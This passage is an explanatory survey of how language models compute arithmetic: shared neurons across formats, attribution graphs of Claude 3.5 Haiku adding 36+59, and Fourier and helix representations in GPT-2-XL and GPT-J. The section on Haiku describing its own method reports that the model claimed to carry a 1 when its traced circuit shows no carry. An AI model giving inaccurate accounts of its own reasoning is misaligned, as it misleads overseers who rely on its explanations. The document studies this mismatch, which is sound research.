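All of this evidence comes from bare expressions such as "226-68=". If the neurons implement rules about numbers, they should also be active when the same subtraction appears in a story or a program. Naganna and colleagues tested this in 2026 on Llama-3-8B and two smaller relatives, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B. They wrote each problem in symbols, as a word problem and as Python code, always so that the answer was the next single token.

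Llama-3-8B got 96.9% of multiplications right when they were written as Python code, 75.4% as symbols and 65.3% as word problems. The gap between code and symbols was wider in Llama-3.2-1B, which got 73.3% right as code and 21.0% as symbols.

For each format and operator, the researchers looked for important neurons using problems that the model had solved. Patching every neuron is slow, so they first used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each patch from gradients without carrying it out. They then patched the top 2,000 candidates in each layer and kept the 200 most important. The overlap between the three formats was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and declined as less important ones were added, which suggests that the formats share a core of important neurons.

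They then ablated the shared neurons in the late MLPs and, separately, all the other neurons in those MLPs. Removing the shared neurons quickly destroyed performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. Keeping only the shared neurons drawn from the top 100 to 500 per layer restored nearly full faithfulness for addition and subtraction. Multiplication and division recovered more slowly. These scores apply only to the late MLPs.

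Naganna and colleagues also tested problems that a model solved in one format but failed in another. For example, Llama-3-8B might solve a problem as Python code but get it wrong in symbols. The researchers copied the activity of the shared neurons at the last position from the successful run into the failed one and checked whether the answer became correct. They also used Nikankin and colleagues' procedure to compare the labels that each shared neuron received in the three formats.

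| Operator | Failures in symbols that the transfer corrected | Neurons with the same types of label in all three formats | Same, expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Over 97% | 53.9% | 5.2% |
| Subtraction | Over 97% | 23.5% | 0.9% |
| Multiplication | 80-85% | 20.1% | 2.4% |
| Division | About 90% from word problems, less consistent from code | 24.8% | 2.1% |

Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost nothing. For addition and subtraction, copying the activity of neurons from only the top 50 or so in each layer was enough.

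Naganna and colleagues infer that the model fails in one format because the shared neurons are in the wrong state, not because it switches to a different circuit. The experiment supports the claim about the neurons' state better than it explains the failure. The copied activity comes from a run that had already found the answer to the same problem, so copying it also copies its contribution to the answer's logits. A correct output afterwards shows that these neurons can deliver the answer in either format. The neurons could have been in the wrong state in the failed run for many reasons, including a fault in earlier layers that corrupted an operand before it reached the equals sign.

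The labels agree less closely across formats than the transfer results might suggest. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons had exactly the same set of label types in all three formats. A looser measure, the number of label types two formats share divided by the number that appear in either, averages 0.75. For multiplication in Llama-3-8B it is 0.76, but shuffling the labels at random gives 0.57 because most of those neurons have many labels. The results are good evidence that the same neurons are used in several formats, at least for problems the model solves, but it is less certain that each neuron follows the same rule in every format.

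### Numbers written as words

The formats in that study all end in a numeral. Two other groups changed the numbers themselves, and their results seem to conflict. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models from six families problems such as "forty-four plus twenty-two equals" in English, Spanish and Italian. The models' median accuracy was 87.4% with numerals, but 36.4% with English number words, 17.9% with Spanish and 6.8% with Italian.

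For each model and format, de Varda and colleagues defined the circuit as the 1% of MLP neurons with the highest attribution scores. The overlap with the model's own numeral circuit (shared neurons divided by neurons in either) was 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian. An overlap of 0.145 means that about a quarter of the neurons in the English circuit were also in the numeral circuit. That is far above the 1% expected by chance, but most of the neurons in the two circuits still differed.

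Much of the difference from Naganna and colleagues' results may come from the choice of problems. They identified neurons only on problems the model had solved, while de Varda and colleagues included the many it got wrong. Within a single format, the model used the numeral circuit more on problems it answered correctly. This held for every combination of model and language with at least 30 correct answers. The model almost always failed when it barely engaged the numeral circuit, but it sometimes failed even when it engaged the circuit. Both studies are therefore compatible with a model that reuses its numeral neurons when it succeeds with number words and often fails to activate them properly. De Varda and colleagues can tell that the same neurons are involved, but not what they compute.

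Kisako and colleagues found similar circuits for "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" in five models. They compared connections between whole heads and whole MLPs, which wouldn't show whether the two problems used different neurons within the same MLP. Their expressions used much smaller numbers than the two- and three-digit ones in de Varda and colleagues' test. When they asked the models to spell out "2 * 1 + 3" in words without calculating it, the models used a different circuit, so the numerals alone don't activate the arithmetic circuit.

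## Tracing 36 + 59 through Claude 3.5 Haiku

Nikankin and colleagues did not trace where a neuron that fires when an answer ends in 8 gets its information about that last digit. Two papers that Anthropic published in March 2025 trace this step in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company released the previous October. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and uses "36+59=" as one of its examples. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) looks at what else the same addition features do.

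### A stand-in for the MLPs

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, the kind of network that Goodfire used to imitate the MLPs of GPT-2 small. They analyzed its features instead of neurons, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Haiku's transcoder has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at any one token.

Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer. If the stream matches the feature's input pattern closely enough to pass a threshold, the feature becomes active. It then contributes to the output of the MLP in that layer and in every later layer, with a separate output vector for each. If a stands for the features' activity and W for their output vectors, the transcoder's imitation of the MLP in layer ℓ is

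$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'}$$

Training penalises the transcoder for differences from the real MLP outputs and for having many features active at once. The cross-layer design keeps the resulting diagrams short because language models often repeat the same information in successive layers, and a single cross-layer feature can represent all the repetitions.

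The imitation of Haiku is far from exact, with a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues also studied a small 18-layer research model. When they replaced its MLPs with a 10-million-feature transcoder, its top prediction matched the original model's on only half of the test tokens, which excluded the easiest ones.

To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore correct the imitation by adding back, at every layer and position, the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's. They also reuse the original model's values for that prompt for the attention patterns, which determine the positions each head reads from, and for the factors that rescale the residual stream. These corrections force the output to match Haiku's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two reach the answer in the same way.

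### From features to an attribution graph

With attention and rescaling fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from whatever came before it. The arrows in an attribution graph show these contributions for one prompt. The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the most likely output tokens and the corrections, shown as "error nodes". Error nodes have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, because the missing part can't be traced back through the transcoder.

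The arrow from a feature s to a feature t has the strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where a is the activity of s and w is the weight of the connection on that prompt. In an invented example, if a feature has an activity of 4 and its connection to another has a weight of 0.5, the arrow has a strength of 2. The strengths of all the arrows into a feature add up to its total input.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. The researchers remove the nodes that have little influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about 80% of the explained behaviour. They then group by hand the remaining features that seem to do the same job on that prompt. The published diagram of 36+59 shows these groups instead of individual features.

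### Ten thousand sums

Researchers usually label a feature by reading passages of text in which it is active, but for addition Ameisen and colleagues could test every input. They ran the model on all 10,000 prompts from "calc: 0+0=" to "calc: 99+99=" and recorded each feature's activity at the equals sign. (The smaller model, which needs the prefix "calc:" to do well, got 98.6% of the sums right, and Haiku got all of them.) They drew the results as operand plots, laid out like Nikankin and colleagues' maps of neurons. For sums of this size, an operand plot shows every case in which the feature is active.

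The plots show three main types of feature.

| Pattern on the plot | Type of feature | When it is active | Example from 36+59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal or vertical stripes | Add feature | One operand fits a condition | "Add something ending in 9" |
| Separate points or patches, often in a grid | Lookup-table feature | Each operand fits a condition of its own | "One ends in 6, the other in 9" |
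| Diagonal stripes | Sum feature | The sum fits a condition | "The sum ends in 5" |

Some features respond to an exact last digit, and others to a range of numbers, which can be 2 to 50 numbers wide. Many depend on the remainder after division by 10 or 100, and a few on the remainder after division by 2, 5, 25 or 50. Some respond to how a number is written, for example whether it starts with 51, but these have little influence on the answer.

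Other features are active on most of the prompts regardless of the operands. Many seem to represent only that the text is about mathematics, or to make any number a more likely output. One promotes "simple" numbers, including small ones, multiples of 100 and a few others such as 360.

The plots also exposed labeling mistakes. The researchers had relied on passages of text alone when they mislabeled the feature for 6 and 9 as one for sums ending in 5, because the text usually continued with a number ending in 5. An operand plot makes the two easy to distinguish, since a true "ends in 5" feature would also respond to 7 and 8. Most subjects have no equivalent of an operand plot, so labels for features outside arithmetic probably contain more errors of this kind.

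### The paths to 95

Features at the positions of 36 and 59 separately represent each number's last digit, approximate size and exact value. Attention then carries this information to the equals sign, where most of the computation happens.

On the last-digit path, a feature for the final 9 in 59 activates the feature "add something ending in 9". Together with the information that 36 ends in 6, this feature activates the lookup-table feature for 6 and 9, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

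Ameisen and colleagues describe two more paths, one of low and one of medium precision, that estimate the sum. The diagram shows one group of lookup-table features for "about 40 plus about 50" and another for "about 36 plus about 60". Both lead towards features for a sum near 92. The second group is presumably the medium-precision path, though Lindsey and colleagues describe it as part of a single low-precision path. The labels are approximate, and a feature labelled "near 92" is also active when the sum is 95.

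The paths meet in features for sums whose last two digits are 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. These features and many of the earlier ones contribute directly to the output.

No group in the diagram represents a carried 1. The size paths don't need one because they add the approximate values of the two numbers instead of adding digit by digit.

### The parallelogram constraint

The lookup-table features provide a necessary intermediate step. The model has information about both operands at the equals sign, but Ameisen and colleagues give a short proof that no single feature for "the sum is 5" can work by reading them directly.

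Suppose a feature reads the operands a and b directly, and attention copies each one in the same way whatever the other is. The feature's input is then a sum of separate contributions,

$$h(a,b) = p(a) + q(b) + c$$

where p and q can be any functions and c is a constant. The feature is active when h is above some threshold. For any four numbers x, y, z and w,

$$h(x,y) + h(z,w) = h(x,w) + h(z,y)$$

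because both sides contain p(x), p(z), q(y), q(w) and two copies of c. If both terms on the left are above the threshold, their total is more than twice the threshold. The terms on the right have the same total, so at least one of them must be above the threshold too. The feature therefore has to be active for x+w or z+y as well. This is the parallelogram constraint.

On an operand plot, a one-step feature that is active at two opposite corners of a rectangle must also be active at one of the other two. A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active for 1+4 and 2+3, so it must also be active for 1+3 or 2+4, which sum to 4 and 6. A one-step feature therefore cannot form a diagonal stripe, because any two points on the stripe are opposite corners of a rectangle whose other corners lie off it.

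The same argument rules out a one-step feature for "the sum is near 92". Such a feature would be active for 30+62 and 62+30, so it would also be active for at least one of 30+30 and 62+62, and neither of those sums is near 92. A one-step feature for "the sum is at least 92" is possible, because the model can add the sizes and compare the total with a threshold.

A lookup-table feature satisfies the constraint if it requires one condition on each operand. Let p(a) be 1 when the first operand ends in 6, let q(b) be 1 when the second ends in 9, and set the threshold at 1.5. The feature is then active for 36+59 and 16+29, and also for the other two corners of the rectangle, 36+29 and 16+59, as it should be. A later feature can add up the outputs of several lookup-table features, such as those for 6 and 9, 7 and 8, and 1 and 4, and become active when any of them is. The constraint doesn't prevent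 this later feature from representing "the sum ends in 5", because its inputs are the lookup-table features rather than the operands themselves.

Lindsey and colleagues report that the feature for 6 and 9 responds to the digits in either order. If this is exactly right, the feature can't be computed in one step, because a one-step feature that responded to both orders would also have to respond to two 6s or two 9s. The add features may provide the earlier step that the lookup-table feature needs, since some of them are active when either operand meets a condition.

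The constraint proves that the model needs an intermediate step, but it need not be a lookup table. A model could also compute "at least 5" and "at least 6" in one layer, then subtract the second result from the first in the next layer. Only the attribution graph and the interventions show that Haiku uses lookup tables.

### Connections that hold for every sum

An attribution graph covers one prompt, and the model might treat 36+59 differently from other sums. So Ameisen and colleagues also measured how closely each feature's output vectors match the input pattern of every later feature. This gives each pair of features a weight for the direct route through the residual stream, and the weight is the same on every prompt.

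These weights are hard to interpret across the whole transcoder. Because so many features share one residual stream, some pairs that are never active together still have large weights, which have no effect. The researchers avoided most of this problem by keeping only the features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums. They published the connections between 2,931 such features in the 18-layer model.

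Most of the remaining connections made sense. Features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from the lookup-table features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, among others. The lookup-table features also affect the output directly, so the one for 6 + 9 raises the logits of numbers ending in 5. In this role, it is a heuristic like those Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama-3-8B. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last layers.

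Ameisen and colleagues call this a "graph of heuristics", in contrast to Nikankin and colleagues' unordered bag. The connections between heuristics partly explain how a neuron can respond to the last digit of an answer before the model has produced it, at least if Llama-3-8B works similarly. The structure isn't unique to Haiku, since the 18-layer model has the same families of features. They are less precise in that model, which may be why it makes more mistakes. The computation could also be divided into different features, since many of these resemble sums of periodic functions of the operands.

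### Suppressing parts of the circuit

To check that Haiku itself uses these paths, the researchers suppressed each group of features in the original model. They first ran the prompt normally and recorded the output of every MLP. On a second run, they adjusted the recorded outputs to suppress the group, substituted them up to a chosen layer, and let the later layers run as usual. They set the suppressed features to negative values rather than zero. The paper's text describes multiplying each feature's original value by minus one, but its chart gives a factor of minus two.

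Suppressing the "ends in 6" features weakened the whole last-digit path, including the lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 and the features for sums ending in 5 and in 95. The features for a sum near 92 were mostly unchanged. Haiku then output 98 with high confidence.

Both experiments support the claim that the last digit can change while the tens digit stays at 9, but they don't explain which digit replaces the 5. The 98 would make sense if the model, with only a 9 left, added 9 to itself and got a last digit of 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should leave two 6s and give 92, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such arithmetic. Pushing a feature below zero puts the model in a state it would not normally enter, so the replacement digit may depend on accidental effects.

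Suppressing features for the approximate size of 36 or 59 weakened the size lookup-table features and the features for a sum near 92, but did not affect the last-digit path.

When the researchers suppressed the lookup-table features for 6 and 9, Haiku's probability spread over a range of about five numbers, which suggests that the rest of the model can narrow the answer that far without the last-digit path. Suppressing the later features for sums ending in 95 spread the probability over a wider range.

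Part of this agreement with the graph was inevitable, because suppressing a feature while attention is held fixed almost has to change the features it feeds directly. The effects further along the path and on the answer are the informative results. The researchers usually tried several layers for an intervention and kept the one with the largest effect, so the measured effects are probably on the high side.

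The experiments don't measure how much each pathway contributes to the answer, because Ameisen and colleagues studied one sum and used interventions stronger than setting features to zero. They say that setting features to zero was often too weak to meaningfully change a model's predictions, probably because the features capture only part of each mechanism.

### Journal dates and tables of costs

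The lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no plus sign. Lindsey and colleagues found this by looking through the passages where the feature was most active.

One passage is a table of astronomical observations with start and end times. The periods last 38 to 39 minutes, and the feature is active where a period that began at minute 6 should end at minute 45. Another is a table of business costs that rise by roughly the same amount each row. The feature is active around the step from $26,880 to $35,820. (The paper gives the increase as $8,970, which fits the first rows, but this last step is $8,940.) The 6 and the 9 probably come from the thousands, since 26 thousand plus nearly 9 thousand is about 35 thousand.

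In academic citations, the feature helps predict the year of publication. One citation gives volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which published its first volume in 1960. Volume 36 therefore appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the last two digits come from the same sum, 36 + 59. In this citation's attribution graph, Lindsey and colleagues recognised five features from the graphs for plain addition. These worked with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in a year ending in 0.

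Haiku could have memorised that volume 36 of *Polymer* dates from 1995. To test whether the addition features mattered, the researchers suppressed the lookup-table features for 6 and 9 and activated those for 9 and 9 instead. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the model works out the last digit from the pair. The lookup-table features had only a weak direct effect on the output, so most of the change came through the later sum and output features. This is better evidence of reuse than the feature's activity in the passages, since it might be active there without contributing anything. The experiment doesn't explain how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition or how it identifies the numbers to add.

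In these examples, the sum is the number the model has to produce next. In "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", which Haiku correctly completes with 27, the sum is only an intermediate result. The lookup-table features here are for 4 and 5 instead of 6 and 9. They push the output towards 9, as they would in a plain sum, but they also activate features that use the 9 in the multiplication. Other features represent the type of expression and seem to favour using the 9 in the multiplication. Lindsey and colleagues suggest, based on a single graph, that this is how the model reuses its addition circuit.

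### How Haiku describes its own method

After Haiku answered 36+59 with 95, Lindsey and colleagues asked it how it got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The researchers also traced the 95 in this longer prompt and found the same input, add, lookup-table and sum features as before.

The description is partly right. The model seems to have memorised that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5, as people do when they learn column addition. But nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying a 1 or adding 3 and 5.

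The graph is incomplete, so a carry could be hidden in the error nodes. The experiment on the lookup-table features for 6 and 9 gives some reason to doubt this. If the tens digit depended on a carry from those features, suppressing them should have moved some of the probability to answers about ten lower, near 85. Instead, the probability spread over only about five numbers.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to differences in how the model learned the two skills. It learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, which mostly describe the school method, but it learned to add because training rewarded the right next token, and no text described the resulting circuit. On this account, the reply is a prediction of how a person would explain the sum. This one exchange can't establish how often Haiku's explanations differ from its computation, but it is a clear case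 in which researchers could compare the two.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even there the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Addition is one of the most favourable cases because the researchers can test every two-digit sum and already know what a correct answer requires.

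The graphs also don't explain why attention heads read from the positions they do. In one multiple-choice question, the graph showed that Haiku chose B because a feature marked B as the right answer, but it left out the attention step that had found the right answer. For addition, this gap matters less if Haiku's heads only copy the operands to the equals sign, as the important heads in Llama-3-8B do. In a later paper on its Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic added a way to attribute attention patterns to features.

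Even where the transcoder reproduces the MLPs' outputs well, it may compute them differently. Ameisen and colleagues tested this in the 18-layer model by making the same small change to the original and to the corrected imitation. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be a perfect match), but the differences grew considerably over the following layers. On 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. The graphs are therefore a reasonable guide to which features matter, but a poor guide to the exact size of an effect many layers later.

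The grouping of features by hand is harder to evaluate. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groups they needed. Features are also often narrower than their labels. When they looked for a feature that promotes the word "during" in twelve different prompts, they found none that was active in all twelve. "The 6-and-9 feature" may likewise be several narrower features, and another researcher might group features into the three paths differently.

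Other researchers have since tried to automate this step. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a method in which a language model writes variations of a prompt to help interpret the features. The method uses a public transcoder for Gemma-2-2B with about 2.5 million features, and also holds attention fixed. *ADAG* (2026) describes a pipeline that sorts features into 64 groups and writes descriptions of them without human help. It tests the pipeline on questions about the capitals of American states, a task whose circuit earlier researchers had worked out by hand.

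## Numbers as rotations in GPT-2-XL and GPT-J

The activity of a feature for sums ending in 5 repeats with a period of 10 as the sum grows. Many of the addition features in Claude 3.5 Haiku resemble combinations of such repeating patterns. Two other groups of researchers studied the patterns themselves. In their account, a model represents a number as a position on each of several circles and adds two numbers by combining rotations.

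### A number as an angle

A dial with ten evenly spaced marks, from 0 to 9, can represent numbers as rotations. The pointer starts at 0 and moves one mark, or 36 degrees, for each unit. For the number 36, it goes round three times and stops at the 6, which is at 216 degrees. For 59, it stops at the 9, at 324 degrees. All numbers with the same last digit share a position.

A circle can have any period T. A network can store the position of a number n on it as two coordinates,

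$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right)$$

where 2π is a full turn. This pair is a Fourier feature, and for whole numbers it contains the same information as the remainder of n after division by T. The name comes from the Fourier transform, which re-expresses any pattern as a sum of waves with different periods.

Adding two numbers means adding their angles. On the period-10 circle, 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324 degrees. These angles add up to 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180 degrees. The mark at 180 degrees is 5, the last digit of 36+59. The same method works on the other circles.

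| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum, minus full turns | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | The answer is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | The answer ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | The last two digits are 95 |

To choose an answer, a model could score each candidate c by how well it matches the sum on every circle:

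$$S(c) = \sum_{T} \cos\frac{2\pi(a+b-c)}{T}$$

Each cosine is 1 if the candidate is at the right position on the circle and -1 if it is on the opposite side. With periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, 95 scores 4.00, 85 scores 3.81 and 96 scores 1.12. The three shorter periods determine the last digit, and only the period of 100 separates 95 from 85.

The circle of period 10 already determines the last digit, but the circles of periods 2 and 5 help separate the scores of nearby numbers. The scores of 95 and 96, for example, differ by 2.88. The period-10 circle contributes only 0.19 of this gap because the two numbers are neighbours on it, while the period-2 circle contributes 2.00 because they are on opposite sides of it.

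If these scores were logits, 95 would be about 18 times as likely as 96 but only 1.2 times as likely as 85. A model that worked this way should be off by exactly 10 more often than by 1. It would also need some other information about size to distinguish 95 from 195, because both get the same score.

Adding angles is harder for a network than it looks. If it simply adds the coordinates of 36 and 59 on the period-10 circle, the result points to 270 degrees, halfway between them, instead of 180. The correct angle requires products of the coordinates, as in

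$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$$

The residual stream only adds, so a nonlinear part of the network has to do the multiplication or something equivalent.

### Size and remainders in GPT-2-XL

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a version of GPT-2 with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, to add numbers up to 260 in questions such as "Put together 15 and 93". It got 99.74% of new questions right.

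The researchers applied the logit lens after each layer and found that the model approaches the answer gradually. Between layers 20 and 30, its top prediction is usually wrong but often within 10 of the answer. They then applied it to the output of each attention and MLP layer separately. For 15+93=108, the MLP in layer 33 raises the logits of all even numbers. Attention in layer 40 favours numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 after division by 5 or 10. Most MLPs also favour numbers close to 108.

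A Fourier transform of these logits showed the same pattern across all the test questions. In the last 15 layers, both attention and the MLPs had strong waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. (A wave of period 2.5 repeats every five whole numbers, so it also depends on the remainder after division by 5.) Only the MLPs had strong waves with long periods. For 15+93, the five largest waves in the final logits were enough to give 108 the highest logit.

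Zhou and colleagues tested whether the model relies on these waves by filtering them out. Their filter changes a layer's output as little as possible while removing that output's direct effect on the number logits at the chosen periods. They counted periods up to 10.4 as short.

| Layers filtered | Accuracy without long periods | Accuracy without short periods |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
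| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The errors also fit the worked example. Without the MLPs' long periods, wrong answers were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was still right. Without attention's short periods, they were off by less than 6.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer, while attention mainly works out remainders. The evidence for the MLPs' role is strong, since removing long periods from attention hardly affects accuracy. Attention's role is less certain because the MLPs can supply much of the last-digit information when attention does not. Removing short periods lowers accuracy by 21 points in attention alone and less than 2 in the MLPs alone, but by 73 in both together. Filtering also doesn't show whether a layer works out a remainder or passes on one from an earlier layer.

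The researchers also tried keeping only one wave at a time. With the period-2 wave, the model's answers were correctly odd or even 99.59% of the time. With the period-520 wave, about 96.5% of answers were wrong, but they clustered around the right one. A wave this long is almost flat near its peak, so it gives neighbouring numbers nearly equal support.

### Training the same network from scratch

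GPT-2-XL was pretrained on a large amount of text before Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned it. When they trained the same network from random parameters on the addition questions alone, its accuracy reached only 94.44%. Its layers had no periodic pattern, and all its answers were within 2 of the correct ones. We would expect these errors from a model that estimates the size of the answer without determining its last digit.

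The difference seems to come from the token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token when it enters the network. In pretrained models, the embeddings of numbers already have strong components with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on addition from scratch, it reached only 53.95% accuracy. When they gave it the pretrained embeddings, kept those fixed and trained everything else from random parameters, it reached 100% with each of five random seeds.

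This is good evidence that the embeddings contain something that makes exact addition much easier to learn. It doesn't show that the circles are responsible, because the same embeddings also group numbers by size. A better test would be to remove only the periodic part of the embeddings and retrain the network.

The periodic pattern also appears without fine-tuning. GPT-J and Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, had similar short periods when the prompt contained four solved examples. Of their errors, 93% and 73% respectively were multiples of 10, compared with 100% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 87% for Google's PaLM-2. These errors are consistent with the scores above, where 85 comes close behind 95. But a model that added column by column and made a mistake in the tens column would produce the same errors, so they are weak evidence about models whose activity outsiders can't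 inspect.

### The helix in GPT-J

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for the circles in the residual stream of three models that they had not fine-tuned. On sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%.

After GPT-J's first layer, the activity for different numbers had strong periods of 2, 5 and 10. For numbers below 100, the direction in which the activity varied most was also close to a straight line. A circle and a line together make a helix. As the number grows, its position goes round and round while also moving steadily forward, like a point travelling along a spring. Kantamneni and Tegmark used one line and four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100:

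$$\text{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{2},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{2},\ \ldots,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{100},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{100}\right]^{\top}$$

The matrix C, fitted by linear regression, maps the nine values for each number to a vector in the residual stream. The linear term distinguishes 95 from 195, which would otherwise have the same representation.

The researchers used some judgement in choosing the periods. They picked a period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10. The period of 2 stood out when they analysed 360 numbers but not 361. They therefore relied on patching to show that the helix matters.

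The researchers ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the activity at that number's position with a reconstruction of the activity for the right number. They scored the reconstruction by how much it raised the right answer's logit, at the layer where the effect was largest.

| What they patched in | Rise in the right answer's logit |
|---|---|
| The real activity | 8.34 |
| The helix | 7.21 |
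| The four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The directions of greatest variation | 6.13 |
| A polynomial | 3.09 |

The helix recovered 86% of the full effect with nine values per number. It also worked for numbers left out of the fit. A helix fitted to shuffled numbers had no such effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit arbitrary data. Removing the helix from the residual stream damaged addition about as much as removing all the activity at that position.

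The helix is less complete for other tasks. When GPT-J subtracted 23 from a number, the helix recovered 7.05 out of 7.45. When the model multiplied by 1.5, the helix recovered only 5.16 out of 7.86, less than the directions of greatest variation did. The model's representation of a number must therefore contain something that the helix's nine values miss.

In a test they describe as preliminary, Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether the straight line in GPT-J's activity is enough for addition by adding positions along it. The line fitted the numbers almost perfectly (R² = 0.997), but this method gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums up to 100, while GPT-J itself got over 80% right. Neighbouring numbers are so close together on the line that a little noise changes the answer, whereas on the period-2 circle they are as far apart as possible.

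### The Clock account

The researchers propose that GPT-J adds with a "Clock" algorithm, a name that comes from work on small transformers trained on modular addition. Counting layers from 0, it has four steps:

1. GPT-J represents the two numbers as helices at their own positions.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices to the last position.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 use them to build a helix for the sum.
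4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 read this helix and raise the logit of the answer.

The main evidence is that a helix for a+b is a good substitute for the activations at the last position. At some layers, patching in the helix's nine values worked better than patching in the 27 directions of greatest variation.

The attention heads mostly fit the account. Patching 20 of the 448 heads gave 83.9% of the effect of patching them all. Eleven of the 20 mainly carry the helices for a and b to the last position. Another five, mostly in layers 24 to 26, take the helix for the sum from earlier MLPs and pass it directly to the logits. The other four do some of both. If GPT-2-XL has heads like those five, they could explain why its attention layers favour the correct last digit without having computed it.

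Eleven of the MLPs in layers 14 to 27 were enough for 95% of the effect. From layers 14 to 18, the helix for the sum reconstructs the MLPs' output increasingly well, and most of their effect on the answer goes through later layers. From layer 19, more of the effect goes directly to the logits.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also looked at individual neurons. GPT-J still solved 80% of the prompts with about 1% of its neurons active and the rest fixed at their averages. The inputs to the active neurons rise and fall with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. These inputs depend mostly on a and b before layer 19, and mostly on a+b afterwards. When the researchers replaced the real inputs with fitted waves, the model kept roughly 75% of its performance.

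### The missing multiplication

The Clock account doesn't explain how the model performs the addition itself. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 take in helices for a and b and output a helix for a+b. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that these layers use trigonometric identities like the one above, but they couldn't isolate this computation.

Any pattern that depends only on a number's last digit is a sum of waves whose periods are 10 divided by a whole number, such as 10, 5, 2.5 and 2. Lookup tables like those in Haiku could therefore also produce a helix for the sum, so the Clock account need not conflict with partial rules. A good helix fit is strong evidence about how GPT-J stores the sum, but much weaker evidence about how the model computes it.

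The helix account also fits worst in Llama-3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, where patching the helix for a+b had less effect than in GPT-J or Pythia-6.9B. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama's gated MLPs may allow other methods. This is a little surprising, because the trigonometric identities require products, and a gated MLP multiplies two signals that it computes from the same input. *Arithmetic in the Wild* has since added detail about this model, including periods of 20 and 50 and a group of 28 neurons that compute the sum separately for each period.

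When GPT-J gives a wrong number, that number is 10 too low 45.7% of the time and 10 too high 27.9% of the time. The researchers concluded that the fault lies in the last step, reading the answer from the helix, where numbers 10 away get almost as much support as the right one. GPT-J's logits also lean towards smaller numbers, which would explain why it more often answers too low. The researchers had first suspected that the model was forgetting to carry, which should make answers that are 10 too low especially common when the last digits add up to 10 or more. A statistical test found no significant difference, which is some evidence against forgotten carries but can't rule them out.

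### The same periods in other models

Models from different companies represent numbers in similar ways. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared the number embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. The 63 strongest frequencies in these embeddings were the same in every model, which was not true of the embeddings of other tokens. The researchers also trained probes based on sine waves to read numbers from the internal activity of six models, and most reached over 90% accuracy.

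These probes worked on numbers in ordinary text, such as text about medicine or cooking. In Llama-3.2-1B, probes trained on ordinary text also worked on arithmetic prompts, but those trained on arithmetic prompts did much worse on ordinary text. Findings from arithmetic prompts may therefore not carry over fully to other contexts. All of these models have a single token for each number from 0 to 999. The comparison therefore doesn't cover models that split numbers into digits, such as Gemma 4, where a periodic code worked much less well.

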